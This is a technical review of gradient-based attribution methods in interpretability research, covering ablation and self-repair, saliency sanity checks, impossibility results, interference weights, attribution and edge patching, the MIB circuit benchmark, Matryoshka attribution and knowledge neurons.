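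This matters for weights because zeroing all of a head's output weights replaces its output with zeros. For one head in a small model, Rushing and Nanda found that the scale shrank on 91 per cent of the tokens examined when they replaced the head's output with its output from other text, and on all of them when they replaced it with zeros. For another head, substituting zeros could raise the correct logit even when the head had been helping.

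Erasure is another mechanism, in which a later component cancels part of an earlier one's effect. Suppose an early component adds x to a logit and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7x. The early component's direct effect is x, but removing it also removes the later response, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. Backpropagation includes both paths from the early component to the logit, which gives a slope of 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. Gradient times activation therefore agrees with ablation here, and the direct effect is misleading.

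Such partial cancellation seems to be common even without ablation. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses cosine similarity to compare what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. In five of seven model families, a layer partly reversed what the previous layer had added, with similarities that averaged about −0.2 and went as low as −0.4. The pattern was absent at the start of training and developed during pretraining. When Patrawala and colleagues changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion, a kind of response that a gradient can capture.

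Gradient attributions mislead when a backup component activates only after another component's contribution drops. Suppose a component contributes a = 2 to the output, and a backup adds ReLU(1.5 − a). At a = 2, the backup adds nothing and its slope is zero, so gradient times activation gives the component a score of 2. But if a drops to zero, the backup adds 1.5, and the output falls by only 0.5.

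When only a moves, integrated gradients give it a score of exactly 0.5, which by completeness equals the effect of deleting it. When a and s both rise from zero, a gets 1.44, almost three times that effect. The silent backup, s, gets 0.56, although deleting it alone changes nothing. Moving many weights at once from a zero baseline can produce the same mismatch.

It isn't obvious that ablation should settle such disagreements. If a backup fully replaces a head, we could call the head irrelevant, or important but compensated for, and Rushing and Nanda leave that question open. They argue that much research only needs to know which components matter. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so partial repair often won't change which ones are identified, although borderline components can be misclassified. They also recommend either holding the normalisation scale fixed or avoiding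 zero ablation. If the purpose is to remove a behaviour, researchers have little choice but to test the component and its suspected backups together.

### Do the scores depend on what the network learned?

In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey explained that they stopped using attributions to break a network into parts because attributions often approximate causal importance poorly and sometimes fail basic sanity checks. The best-known checks, from Adebayo and colleagues' *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), are based on the idea that an explanation of a trained network should change if the network loses what it learned.

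Adebayo and colleagues tested maps of pixel scores for image classifiers in two ways. First, they replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps before and after. Second, they trained a network on randomly shuffled labels, which it could only memorise, and compared its maps with those from a normally trained network.

Plain gradients passed, as did Grad-CAM, which scores regions of an image using a late layer's activations and gradients. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative signals at each ReLU during the backward pass, and its combination with Grad-CAM both failed because their maps hardly changed when the upper layers were randomized. Integrated gradients and gradient times input had a milder problem. Both multiply by the image, so their maps could still show its outlines when the network was random, which could persuade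 a viewer that the network had found the object.

Yona and Greenfeld objected in 2021 that the images could explain some of these results. If the object is the only prominent thing in a picture, maps for a trained and an untrained network may both highlight it, whatever the attribution method. They designed simple tasks to separate the effect of the task from that of the method, and found that some of the original conclusions appeared to come from the task.

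Binder and colleagues criticised the weight test in 2023. Randomising from the top down leaves the lower layers intact, and channels with large activations there are still likely to strongly influence the output, so even a good explanation should change only partly. They also showed that uninformative, noise-like maps easily score well on the test, and that its ranking of methods disagrees with rankings based on how the output responds to changes in the input. A method that fails the test is suspect, but the size of the change in its maps is a poor basis for ranking it.

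The weight test is even easier to pass when the scores are for weights. Gradient times weight includes the weight itself, so replacing the weight changes the score even if the gradient carries no information. Scoring weights by size alone, without reference to the behaviour, would also pass. Completeness doesn't help either, since it also holds in a random network.

A more demanding version would leave one layer alone, randomise the layers after it, and check whether the scores in the unchanged layer change. If we replace v = 3 with v = −1 in the two-weight network, the integrated-gradients score of w goes from 3 to −1, as it should, while the size of w stays at 2. Weight size would therefore fail this check as a measure of importance, but passing the check wouldn't show that a method's scores are accurate.

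### One score, opposite behaviour

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, gave a more general reason for caution. They asked whether a feature's score can tell us about local counterfactual behaviour, meaning what the model would output if that feature changed a little. An example is whether a slightly higher income would improve a loan applicant's chances.

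The theorem assumes that the attribution method is complete and linear. Linear here means only that if the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, satisfy both conditions. The theorem also assumes that the baseline reaches beyond the small neighbourhood in question. Finally, the class of possible models must be rich enough to contain models that have whichever local behaviour the user wants to test for and are simple piecewise linear functions elsewhere. Moderately large ReLU networks meet this requirement.

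Suppose a user applies a rule to the score to decide whether the output rises or falls as the feature increases. The theorem implies that the rule's lowest success rate on any rising model and its lowest success rate on any falling model add up to at most 1, which tossing a coin also achieves. The same bound holds for any other pair of local behaviours in the class.

Three models with a single input t show why. The input is t = 1 and the baseline is t = 0:

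| Model | Integrated gradients | Slope at t = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| t | 1 | 1 |
| 4 · ReLU(t) − 6 · ReLU(t − 0.5) | 1 | −2 |
| max(t, 1 − t) | 0 | 1 |

The first two models have the same score, but raising t raises the output of one and lowers the output of the other. The first and third models are identical near t = 1 but have different scores. With one input, completeness requires the score to equal the difference between the outputs at t = 1 and t = 0, so the score can't also measure the slope at t = 1. A plain gradient gives the correct slope for all three models.

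The theorem concerns the worst case, and the scores could be more reliable for trained models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also studied average performance. They proved that, for one simple family of polynomials with random coefficients, the score has the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time.

They also trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They tested whether each method could identify which direction of change in a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. Integrated gradients and SHAP performed about as well as guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients and two other local methods sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did much better than guessing on images. These results are evidence against using integrated gradients for local questions, but not against using them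 to divide a total into shares, which the tests didn't cover.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once, because equally good models can rely on those features differently.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove their theorem for input features, and the proof doesn't transfer directly to weights. In the original problem, the user doesn't know which function from a rich class the model computes. With weights, the architecture and the input x fix a single function of θ, B(x, θ), which anyone with the model can evaluate at any θ. The proof also uses models that depend on only one feature near the input, but an ordinary network can't depend on only one weight in this way. For instance, in a network without biases, scaling up the last layer changes any nonzero output.

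This proof does not apply when the architecture is fixed, but the failure can still occur with weights. Suppose t in the second model of the table is a first-layer weight that multiplies an input of 1, and the later layers compute the rest of the formula. If the baseline network differs from the trained one only in t, then t has a score of 1, even though raising t lowers the output. How often trained networks contain such weights is an empirical question.

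Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the task precisely and then using a method that addresses it directly. For local behaviour, the simplest such method is to change a feature many times and run the model each time. In one of their examples, this takes roughly 20,000 runs to detect, with over 90 per cent sensitivity and no false alarms, whether a model responds to any of ten features. The method is practical for a few suspicious weights but not for millions.

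Arora and colleagues, who train a mask to rank components, argue that the theorem doesn't apply to their method because it learns only an order, so completeness doesn't constrain it, and because it optimises a loss that the user chooses. The second reason is more convincing, as they say. But optimising a task directly helps only with that task, so a mask trained to find weights that together preserve a behaviour needn't predict what a small change to one of them would do.

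### Large weights that are side effects

A score can also describe a weight's effect correctly but mislead readers about what the network learned to do. This can happen when a network represents more features than it has dimensions, which researchers call superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* shows that small ReLU networks do this when each feature is rarely active, although the features then interfere with each other.

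For example, a network can represent three features in two dimensions as unit vectors 120 degrees apart. If the network only has to reproduce its input, the ideal connection is 1 from each feature to itself and 0 between different features. The actual connection between two features is the dot product of their vectors, which is 1 for a feature with itself and −0.5 for two different features.

If only the first feature is active, the results are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and a ReLU turns them into the correct 1, 0 and 0. If the first two are both active, the results are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, and the network outputs 0.5, 0.5 and 0 instead of 1, 1 and 0. So the −0.5 connections are harmless on some inputs and harmful on others. They exist only because three arrows have to share two dimensions.

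Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, studied a larger version. Their target circuit is y = ReLU(Ax + v), where most entries of the matrix A are zero. The trained network has to squeeze 128 features through 16 dimensions:

h = W_down · x, and y′ = ReLU(W_up · h + b).

The product U = W_up · W_down holds the virtual weights, which are the effective connections from each input feature to each output feature. Ideally U would match A, but the narrow middle layer prevents this. Interference weights can be defined as the difference between the observed and ideal connections, or as the virtual weights that don't lower the loss, which can be found by ablating each virtual weight.

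In this model, the useful weights and the interference weights overlap in size, so no size threshold can separate them. Olah and colleagues found another clue when they trained a simpler model twice from different random seeds. The useful weights were clearly positive both times, while the interference weights in the two runs were unrelated.

Ablating every virtual weight in a large model takes too much compute, so they also tried four substitutes that need less: the weight's size, its average contribution when the output feature is active, a version of that average that gives more importance to strong outputs, and how often the two features are active together. They describe the whole note as preliminary and ask readers to have low confidence in it.

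Arora and colleagues used a version of this toy model to compare attribution methods. Unlike the original, their version kept W_down frozen, because this reliably reproduced the overlap between useful and interfering weights. Expected gradients and their own mask method did far better than the four substitutes. Expected gradients were best at finding the nonzero entries of A, and both methods came close to the ranking from single ablations. When they kept only the highest-ranked weights and set the rest to zero, one version of the mask method did best and reached a lower loss than the full network. These results are encouraging for gradient attributions, but they come from one small model, and the test comes from the developers of one of the methods.

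In a more realistic example, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) trained a one-layer transformer language model with 2.9 million parameters and expanded it into about 331 million virtual weights (*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*). The largest direct connection from the token "IN" to a possible next token was to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. This connection therefore makes the prediction worse whenever it affects the output.

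To find such cases, they measured two properties. A weight's helpfulness is the average rise in loss when it is ablated, and its effectiveness is an estimate of how much it changes the output probabilities:

effectiveness = ½ · E[ Var_p(a) ],

where a is the list of the weight's contributions to the logits, p holds the model's output probabilities, and E averages over the text. Suppose one weight adds 5 to the logit of a token with a probability of 0.0001, and another adds 1 to the logit of a token with a probability of 0.5. Their effectiveness is about 0.00125 and 0.125, so the second is 100 times as effective although its contribution to the logit is five times smaller. The connection to "utions" was about a thousand times less effective than the most effective connections from "IN", because other parts of the model had already made that token very unlikely.

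The size of a virtual weight sometimes did indicate whether it was helpful. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights connected it to tokens that occur in Chinese, and those weights were helpful. But across the whole model, helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size. The most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful, while those of moderate effectiveness were a mixture. Removing the least effective 70 per cent of weights raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats (units of log-probability), and removing 85 per cent raised it by less than 0.1. But nearly half of the weights in a random sample had a positive average helpfulness, so discarding interference still leaves tens of millions of weights to understand.

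These findings suggest using the loss on real data as the behaviour measure B to find what a network learned to do. The connection to the token "utions" scores highly if B is that token's logit, but counts as harmful if B measures how well the model predicts real text. The loss won't help explain a mistake, though, because interference may have caused it.

Virtual weights also aren't parameters. Arora and colleagues' test network has 16,384 virtual weights but only 4,096 numbers in W_up and W_down, and each of those numbers affects 128 virtual weights. Turner and colleagues point out that deleting a single virtual weight doesn't correspond to any edit of the original parameters. A parameter's score therefore combines its effects through useful connections with its effects through interference. Dividing the parameters differently might separate the two, but according to *Feature Superposition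 in Neural Networks* (2026), nobody has yet tested parameter decomposition on a network whose interference is known in advance.

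## How well do gradient attributions predict interventions on activations?

Researchers have tested gradient attributions on activations far more often than on weights. The formulas are the same, so these tests are evidence about the gradient methods themselves. Tests on activations are easier to run because a model has far fewer attention heads than weights, and a second prompt supplies a natural baseline for every activation.

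### Activation patching and its gradient estimate

Activation patching runs the model on one prompt but replaces one component's activation with the value it has on another prompt. Let x be "The keys to the cabinet", x′ be "The key to the cabinet", and B be the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". If a_n(x) is the activation of component n on x, the effect of patching it is

effect(n) = B(x, with a_n(x) replaced by a_n(x′)) − B(x).

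If patching one attention head lowers B from 4 to 1, the patch's effect is −3, so the model relies on that head to carry the information that the subject is plural.

Each patch takes a separate run of the model. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations for a prompt of 1,024 tokens in Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass:

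effect(n) ≈ (a_n(x′) − a_n(x)) · ∂B/∂a_n, taken at x.

This is gradient times difference with the sign reversed.

Kramár and colleagues rank the components by the absolute size of these estimates, then patch them one at a time from the top of the list. Overestimating a component wastes one run. Underestimating one is worse, because it may rank so low that they never patch it. They found two common causes of such misses.

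### Saturated attention and near-cancellation

An attention head compares a query vector from the current position with a key vector from each position it can attend to, which gives each of those positions a score. A softmax then converts the scores into proportions of attention that add up to 1. When one score is much higher than the others, its proportion is close to 1 and hardly responds to small changes in the scores.

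Suppose a head attends to only two positions, and the first has a score 5 higher than the second. The first position then gets 0.993 of the attention. If patching its key changes the difference to −1, its share falls to 0.269, a change of −0.72. But the slope of its share with respect to the score difference is only 0.0066 at the starting point, so the gradient predicts a change of −6 · 0.0066 = −0.04, about 18 times too small.

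Kramár and colleagues correct this by recomputing the softmax with the patched query or key and using the gradient only for the rest of the model. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two forward passes. In a 12-billion-parameter model with prompts about cities and their countries, this correction accounted for most of the improvement in ranking the attention activations.

The second cause is a near-cancellation between a component's direct effect on the output and its indirect effect through later layers. Suppose the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.95, so the total is 0.05. If the gradient-based estimate of the indirect effect is −1.00, an error of about 5 per cent, the estimated total is zero and the component drops to the bottom of the list. Backpropagation handles partial cancellation well, but when the cancellation is nearly complete, a small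 relative error in the indirect effect causes a large relative error in the total.

The correction, GradDrop, repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time. It then averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates, with a small adjustment for the layer that contains the component. In the example, blocking the layer that carries the indirect effect gives an estimate of 1.00 instead of zero. In a 12-layer model, this makes the average about 0.09, enough to move the component up the list. Kramár and colleagues' results fit this example. In two of the three neurons that the method missed most badly, the direct effects were 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effects, compared with a median of 0.77 among neurons that have a direct effect.

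They tested the method on Pythia language models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters and counted the runs needed to find and confirm the components with the largest effects. Attribution patching needed far fewer runs than patching components in an arbitrary order, in random subsets or in fixed blocks, and the corrections improved it further. Attribution patching was only somewhat less effective on two unrelated passages of ordinary text than on carefully matched prompts. GradDrop was less useful when they averaged over many pairs of prompts, because a component's effects that cancel on one pair often don't cancel on another.

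These results support using gradients to find important components. They provide little evidence about whether the estimated effects have the right size, because Kramár and colleagues evaluated only the ranking. They also didn't measure how often the method overestimates a component's effect, since actually patching the component would reveal the error. To check for important components the method missed, they recommend patching random subsets of the untested components, which gives a statistical upper limit on the largest effect still missing. They expect gradients to work better for neurons and attention heads than for whole layers, because patching a layer makes a larger change, to which the model responds less linearly.

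### From components to circuits

A circuit is a part of a model that can produce a behaviour without the rest. Researchers often define it as a set of edges, where an edge carries one component's output into another component's input. GPT-2 small, an early language model that researchers often study, has 32,491 edges between its attention heads and MLPs. Edge attribution patching (EAP) scores the edge from component u to component v as

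score(u, v) = (a_u(x′) − a_u(x)) · ∂B/∂(input of v), taken at x.

Like any method that uses a single gradient, EAP misses saturated effects. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) therefore introduced EAP-IG, which replaces the gradient at x with an average along a path. EAP-IG blends the token embeddings of x′ and x in m different proportions, runs the model on each blend, and averages the gradients. The paper used m = 5, which in theory makes EAP-IG about five times slower than EAP.

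The improvement matters most when the behaviour measure is the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. KL divergence is convenient because it captures any change in the model's predictions, so nobody has to pick two answer tokens to compare. But on the clean prompt, the unpatched model's divergence from itself is at its minimum, so the gradient is zero, as with the training loss, and EAP scores every edge zero. The blended prompts have nonzero gradients, so EAP-IG still works. Both methods need a corrupted prompt that matches the clean one, as *Beyond Patching* (2026) points out, and this limits the behaviours they can study.

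Arora and colleagues note that conductance is, strictly, the correct version of integrated gradients for hidden activations. EAP-IG instead multiplies an average gradient by an activation's total change. The difference seems to matter little in practice. In their tests on whole components, the two versions scored 0.82 and 0.83 on average.

Hanna and colleagues judged circuits by their faithfulness. They kept the edges in the circuit, gave every other edge its activation from the corrupted prompt, and calculated

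faithfulness = (B of circuit − B on x′) / (B on x − B on x′).

If B is 4 on the clean prompt, −4 on the corrupted prompt and 2 for the circuit, faithfulness is 6/8 = 0.75. They tested six tasks on GPT-2 small, including subject-verb agreement, matching capitals to countries, and indirect object identification. In the last task, for example, the model should complete "When Mary and John met, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

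The EAP-IG circuits were at least as faithful as the EAP circuits, and more faithful on many tasks. Circuits built from real patches were sometimes more faithful than both. The EAP and EAP-IG circuits shared most of their components with circuits that researchers had found through interventions, so comparing components alone would have missed the difference in how faithfully they reproduced the behaviour.

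### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

*MIB* (2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark because there was no large, systematic comparison of methods for finding circuits. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. The tasks are indirect object identification, addition and subtraction, simple multiple-choice questions, and easy and hard science questions from the ARC dataset. The benchmark doesn't test every model on every task, so there are 12 combinations of model and task.

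Each method ranks a model's components or edges. The benchmark software keeps the highest-ranked fraction k, patches everything else, and measures the faithfulness f(k) using the difference between two answer logits. Repeating this for different values of k gives a curve, and the benchmark has two scores based on it:

CPR = ∫₀¹ f(k) dk, and CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(k)| dk.

CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is the area under the curve, so higher is better. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, is the area between the curve and the line f = 1, so lower is better. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) suggests using CPR to find the parts of a model that help it perform a task, and CMD to explain everything the model does on that task, including unwanted behaviour.

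*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025), which introduces the gradient method GIM, criticises CMD for penalising methods that correctly find components with strong negative effects. Including such a component in the circuit lowers faithfulness and makes CMD worse.

Arora and colleagues criticise CPR, partly because a random ranking scores about 0.25. The software measures faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1 to 100 per cent of the model, and joins the points with straight lines. With a random ranking, faithfulness is still about 0 when half of the model remains, and it has to be 1 when all of it remains. The triangle under the line between these two points has an area of ½ · 0.5 · 1 = 0.25, so a CPR of 0.25 should count as a complete failure.

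The score is also insensitive to size differences between small circuits. Suppose one method finds a perfectly faithful circuit with 1 per cent of the components, while another needs 10 per cent. If each method's faithfulness is 0 at all smaller sizes and 1 at all larger ones, their scores are about 0.99 and 0.93. A tenfold difference in circuit size changes CPR by only about 0.07, although the size of a circuit matters a great deal for understanding it.

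Faithfulness can exceed 1 because the logit difference has no upper limit. This can happen when a circuit leaves out components that reduce this difference. Arora and colleagues' second metric, compactness, measures how often the circuit gives the right answer the higher logit, averaged over circuit sizes on a logarithmic scale. Circuit sizes from 0.1 to 1 per cent therefore count as much as sizes from 10 to 100 per cent.

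### Matryoshka attribution

The method that Arora and colleagues propose, Matryoshka attribution, learns a ranking by trying to preserve the behaviour with circuits of many different sizes. Each component n has a score s_n, which starts at zero. One training step works as follows:

1. Choose a random budget k, a whole number from 1 to N − 1, where N is the number of components.
2. Choose a random pair of prompts, x and x′.
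3. Give each component a mask value α_n = σ(s_n + c), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The program searches for the constant c that makes the mask values add up to k.
4. Run the model on x, replacing each component's output with a mixture: α_n times the output it computes in this run, plus 1 − α_n times its output on x′.
5. Measure how well the model still prefers the right answer, backpropagate to the scores, and update them.

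Step 3 is a soft version of keeping the top k components. For example, if four components have scores of 2, 1, −1 and −2, a budget of 2 gives mask values of 0.88, 0.73, 0.27 and 0.12. A budget of 1 gives about 0.58, 0.33, 0.06 and 0.02. Raising the budget raises every mask value but never changes their order, so every larger circuit contains the smaller ones. One training run therefore produces circuits of every size, whereas older mask-learning methods need a separate run for each size.

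The first step has a close connection to integrated gradients. All the scores are still zero, so every component has the same mask value, t = k/N. The model is then a fraction t of the way from the corrupted run to the clean one. Let g_n(t) be the gradient times difference of component n at that point, and let ḡ(t) be the average over all components. By the chain rule,

∂B/∂s_n = t(1 − t) · (g_n(t) − ḡ(t)),

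where t(1 − t) is the slope of σ. Averaging over random budgets is nearly the same as integrating over t from 0 to 1. After one step of plain gradient descent to preserve B, the expected score is therefore proportional to

∫₀¹ 6t(1 − t) · (g_n(t) − ḡ(t)) dt.

This is integrated gradients with extra weight on the middle of the path, minus an average that doesn't affect the ranking. A different distribution of budgets would remove the extra weight and give ordinary integrated gradients. The path is straight in the mask values but may curve in the activations, because each component also receives altered inputs from earlier components.

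The methods diverge after the first step. Components with high scores stay mostly intact while those with low scores are mostly patched, so later gradients come from models that resemble the circuits being tested. The optimiser also matters. Adam divides each gradient by an estimate of its typical size, so with its usual settings the first update depends only on the gradient's sign.

### What the benchmark shows about gradients

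The table gives results from Arora and colleagues for ranking whole attention heads and MLPs. The scores are averages over the 12 combinations on the validation set. The last column counts backward passes, or forward passes for patching.

| Method | CPR | Compactness | Passes per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times difference | 0.46 | 0.15 | 100–1,000 |
| Integrated gradients, 5 steps | 0.82 | 0.29 | 500–5,000 |
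| Integrated gradients, 10 steps | 1.30 | 0.47 | 1,000–10,000 |
| Expected gradients | 1.31 | 0.46 | 100–1,000 |
| Patching each component separately | 1.15 | 0.41 | 63,000–144,000 |
| Differentiable binary masking (older mask learning) | 1.48 | 0.31 | 3,000 |
| Matryoshka attribution | 2.06 | 0.48 | 500 |

Gradient times difference, which uses a single gradient, scored 0.25 on indirect object identification in the three smaller models, the same as a random ranking. Averaging the gradient along a path helped a lot, but only with enough points. Five steps gave a reasonable score in GPT-2 small, the model that Hanna and colleagues used, but in Qwen the score on the same task was 0.25 with five steps and 1.37 with ten. Expected gradients, which sample random points along the path, did as well as ten steps with a tenth of the computation.

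Integrated gradients with ten steps also did better than real patches, although gradient methods are usually presented as approximations to patching that take less compute. This is probably because the benchmark removes many components at once. Patching a single component measures its effect while the rest of the model is intact, whereas integrated gradients measure its effect while everything else is partly patched too.

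Copying one clean activation into the corrupted run averaged only 0.28, hardly better than random. We'd expect this if the components depend on one another, as the weights in the two-weight network do.

Matryoshka attribution had the highest CPR by a wide margin, and on the test set it beat every gradient method in the table on all 12 combinations. Its advantage comes from learning after the first step. Without that learning, its CPR was 1.33, almost the same as that of expected gradients.

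The difference was larger for edges. Arora and colleagues reported in September 2026 that their method ranked first on the benchmark's official leaderboard, which uses a secret test set, with an average score of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. They also say the method takes less compute than the alternatives. This is true of most of them, but expected gradients used only 100 to 1,000 backward passes per task for edges, compared with 5,000 for their method.

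A score of 5.6 is hard to interpret as a sign that the circuits represent the model accurately, because it means that, averaged over circuit sizes, they favoured the right answer several times as strongly as the full model did. By the definitions of the two benchmark scores, the same circuits have an average CMD of at least 4.6, compared with about 0.75 for a random ranking. Matryoshka attribution is very good at finding components that support the right answer, because its training maximises almost the same quantity that CPR measures. Finding these components is useful for strengthening or preserving a behaviour, but less useful for explaining how the whole model arrives at its usual answer.

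Integrated gradients are still competitive on compactness, scoring 0.47 for whole components compared with 0.48 for Matryoshka attribution. For edges, expected gradients scored 0.94 and Matryoshka attribution 0.83. For individual MLP neurons in Llama, integrated gradients averaged 0.60 over eight tasks and Matryoshka attribution 0.56. Choosing small budgets more often during training raised Matryoshka attribution's average to about 0.62, but reduced its CPR from 6.2 to 3.9. Someone looking for the smallest circuit that gives the right answer therefore gains little from Matryoshka attribution and may do better with gradients.

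### Where the methods disagree

Arora and colleagues also compared the rankings. The weaker gradient methods ranked attention heads broadly as Matryoshka attribution did, but ranked MLP blocks differently. Expected gradients, real patches and the other mask-learning methods gave rankings closer to those from Matryoshka attribution. This pattern fits the warning from Kramár and colleagues about large components. An MLP block contains thousands of neurons, so patching it can change a great deal, and a slope measured at one point may not hold over such a large step.

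Results for smaller units support this explanation. On four arithmetic tasks in Llama, gradient times difference scored 0.14 when it ranked heads and whole MLPs, slightly below a random ranking. When it ranked individual neurons, it scored between 1.00 and 1.60. Over all eight tasks, it averaged 1.49 for neurons, as good as integrated gradients at 1.47, though integrated gradients found more compact circuits. Part of the improvement may come from the neuron rankings also treating each position in the prompt separately.

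Correcting for saturated attention had mixed results. GIM makes the softmax less extreme during the backward pass, so that a saturated head still receives a useful gradient. It scored 1.31 with one backward pass per example, as good as ten-step integrated gradients. Attribution patching with both of Kramár and colleagues' corrections, however, scored within 0.03 of the ordinary version on all eight combinations where Arora and colleagues tried both methods, possibly because the corrected version ranks components by the size of their effect regardless of sign, so harmful components enter the circuit early and reduce its CPR. The corrected version may still be better for deciding which components to patch, which is what Kramár and colleagues designed it for.

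## Do the highest-ranked weights control the behaviour?

People who rank weights by attribution usually hope that the highest-ranked weights control the behaviour, so that editing only those weights will change it without affecting anything else the model does. The tests on activations can't show whether this is true, because editing a weight affects how the model processes every input. A large model also has too many weights to test individually, so most experiments change a group of highly ranked weights at once.

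### Designing a fair test

Resetting only the highest-ranked 1 per cent of weights in the trained model to their baseline values tests whether the behaviour depends on them. This deletes the weights if the baseline is zero and restores their earlier values if the baseline is an earlier checkpoint. Transplanting only the trained values of these weights into the baseline model tests whether they are enough to produce the behaviour.

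These interventions can give different answers even in the two-weight network. The table shows the effect on the output at x = 1 of changing one weight, with w = 1 and v = 1 as the earlier checkpoint:

| Intervention | Effect for w | Effect for v |
|---|---|---|
| Delete it from the trained model | −6 | −6 |
| Restore its checkpoint value | −3 | −4 |
| Transplant it into the checkpoint | +1 | +2 |

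Integrated gradients from this checkpoint assign 2 to w and 3 to v. They rank v first, as restoration and transplanting do, but their values don't match the size of any of the effects. A ranking can therefore do well on one intervention and badly on another, so running more than one is worthwhile.

The usual control is to change the same number of randomly chosen weights. This is a weak test, because a random 0.01 per cent of a network's weights will rarely include many that matter. A stricter control uses the largest weights, or those that have changed most since the checkpoint. Gradient times difference and integrated gradients both multiply by Δ_i, so comparing them with a ranking by size of change alone shows how much the gradient adds. The control weights should also come from the same layers as the highest-ranked ones. Otherwise, a method could score well just by favouring layers where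 changing any weights does a lot of damage.

The test also needs to measure behaviours other than the target. Suppose that deleting the top-ranked weights lowers a model's accuracy on subject-verb agreement from 95 to 55 per cent. If its accuracy on arithmetic falls only from 80 to 78 per cent, the weights are fairly specific to agreement, but if it falls to 40 per cent, the whole model probably depends on them. To compare two rankings, one can delete just enough weights from the top of each to bring agreement down to 55 per cent, then compare how far arithmetic accuracy falls.

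The test inputs should differ from those used to compute the scores, since a ranking based on a few examples may reflect quirks of those examples. A weak effect from removing weights is also hard to interpret, because other parts of the model can compensate for the loss of weights it normally uses (self-repair).

Few experiments meet all these conditions. Xie and colleagues' restoration test on image filters comes close, because it included random and largest-change controls and measured deblurring and denoising separately.

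### Filters behind a classifier's mistakes

In *Where do Models go Wrong?*, Levin, Borgnia and colleagues (2021) looked for the parameters responsible for an image classifier's errors. They scored each parameter by the size of its loss gradient, |∂L/∂θ_i|, on a misclassified image, and averaged the scores over each convolutional filter. They used images from outside the training set to avoid vanishing gradients.

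Filters in early layers had large gradients on nearly every image. To find the filters that were unusually important for one image, Levin and colleagues took each filter's score for that image, subtracted the filter's average score over the validation set, and divided by its standard deviation. This serves the same purpose as the subtraction that Xie and colleagues used to separate deblurring filters from denoising ones.

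The main experiment switched off filters in ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier trained on ImageNet, and averaged the results over every validation image that the network had misclassified. Switching off the 100 highest-scoring filters reduced the network's confidence in its wrong answer by up to 30 per cent. Switching off random filters reduced it by about 7 per cent, and switching off the lowest-scoring filters had no effect. Confidence in the right answer rose most with about 20 filters off. With about 30 off, the network classified 12 per cent of these images correctly, the highest proportion for any number of filters. Switching off more than that increasingly removed filters that the network needed to recognise the image.

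The scores help identify which filters produce a wrong answer, even though they ignore the size of the weights and the sign of the gradient. But even the most effective deletion left 88 per cent of the mistakes in place. The test measured only misclassified images, so it doesn't show how many correct answers the same deletions would have spoiled. The high scores on those images were mostly in deeper layers, so random filters from those layers would have been a stricter control.

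Levin and colleagues also compared images by their scores and found that the network often confused the same two classes in images with similar scores. One group consisted of beagles and basset hounds photographed from above or without their legs showing, which hides the main difference between the breeds. Retraining a few of the highest-scoring filters on one image also corrected some mistakes on images with similar scores. This is good evidence that the scores reflect a shared cause, because random damage to the network would be unlikely to fix several related errors at once.

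### Knowledge neurons

The best-known attempt to locate facts in a language model is the work on knowledge neurons by Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*. They used BERT, an early language model that fills in blanks, with prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is __". Their behaviour measure was the probability P of the correct answer, and they scored neurons in the model's MLPs. If neuron j has activation a_j on the prompt, its score is

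score_j = a_j · ∫₀¹ ∂P/∂a_j (with neuron j set to α · a_j) dα.

Only neuron j changes along this path, so by completeness its score is exactly the effect of ablating that neuron alone. Dai and colleagues' program probably changed many neurons together, which would make its scores ordinary integrated gradients, slightly different from these single-neuron effects. With 36,864 neurons, 20 steps and nine prompts, changing each neuron separately would take 6.6 million gradient computations per fact, but they report an average of 13.3 seconds per fact.

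"Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers" kept the neurons that scored above a fifth of the highest score for each prompt. From these, it selected the neurons shared by most prompts for the same fact, and adjusted the required share of prompts until an average of two to five neurons per fact remained. Facts had 4.1 neurons on average. Two facts about the same relation, such as two capitals, shared an average of 1.2 neurons, while facts about different relations shared almost none.

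Dai and colleagues used integrated gradients to choose a few neurons. Setting these neurons to zero reduced the probability of the correct answer by 29 per cent on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31 per cent. For a similar number of neurons chosen by activation size, the changes were −1.5 and −1.3 per cent. Integrated gradients therefore found neurons with much more influence on the answer. Still, a fall of 29 per cent leaves most of the probability in place, so these neurons contribute to the answer without fully controlling it.

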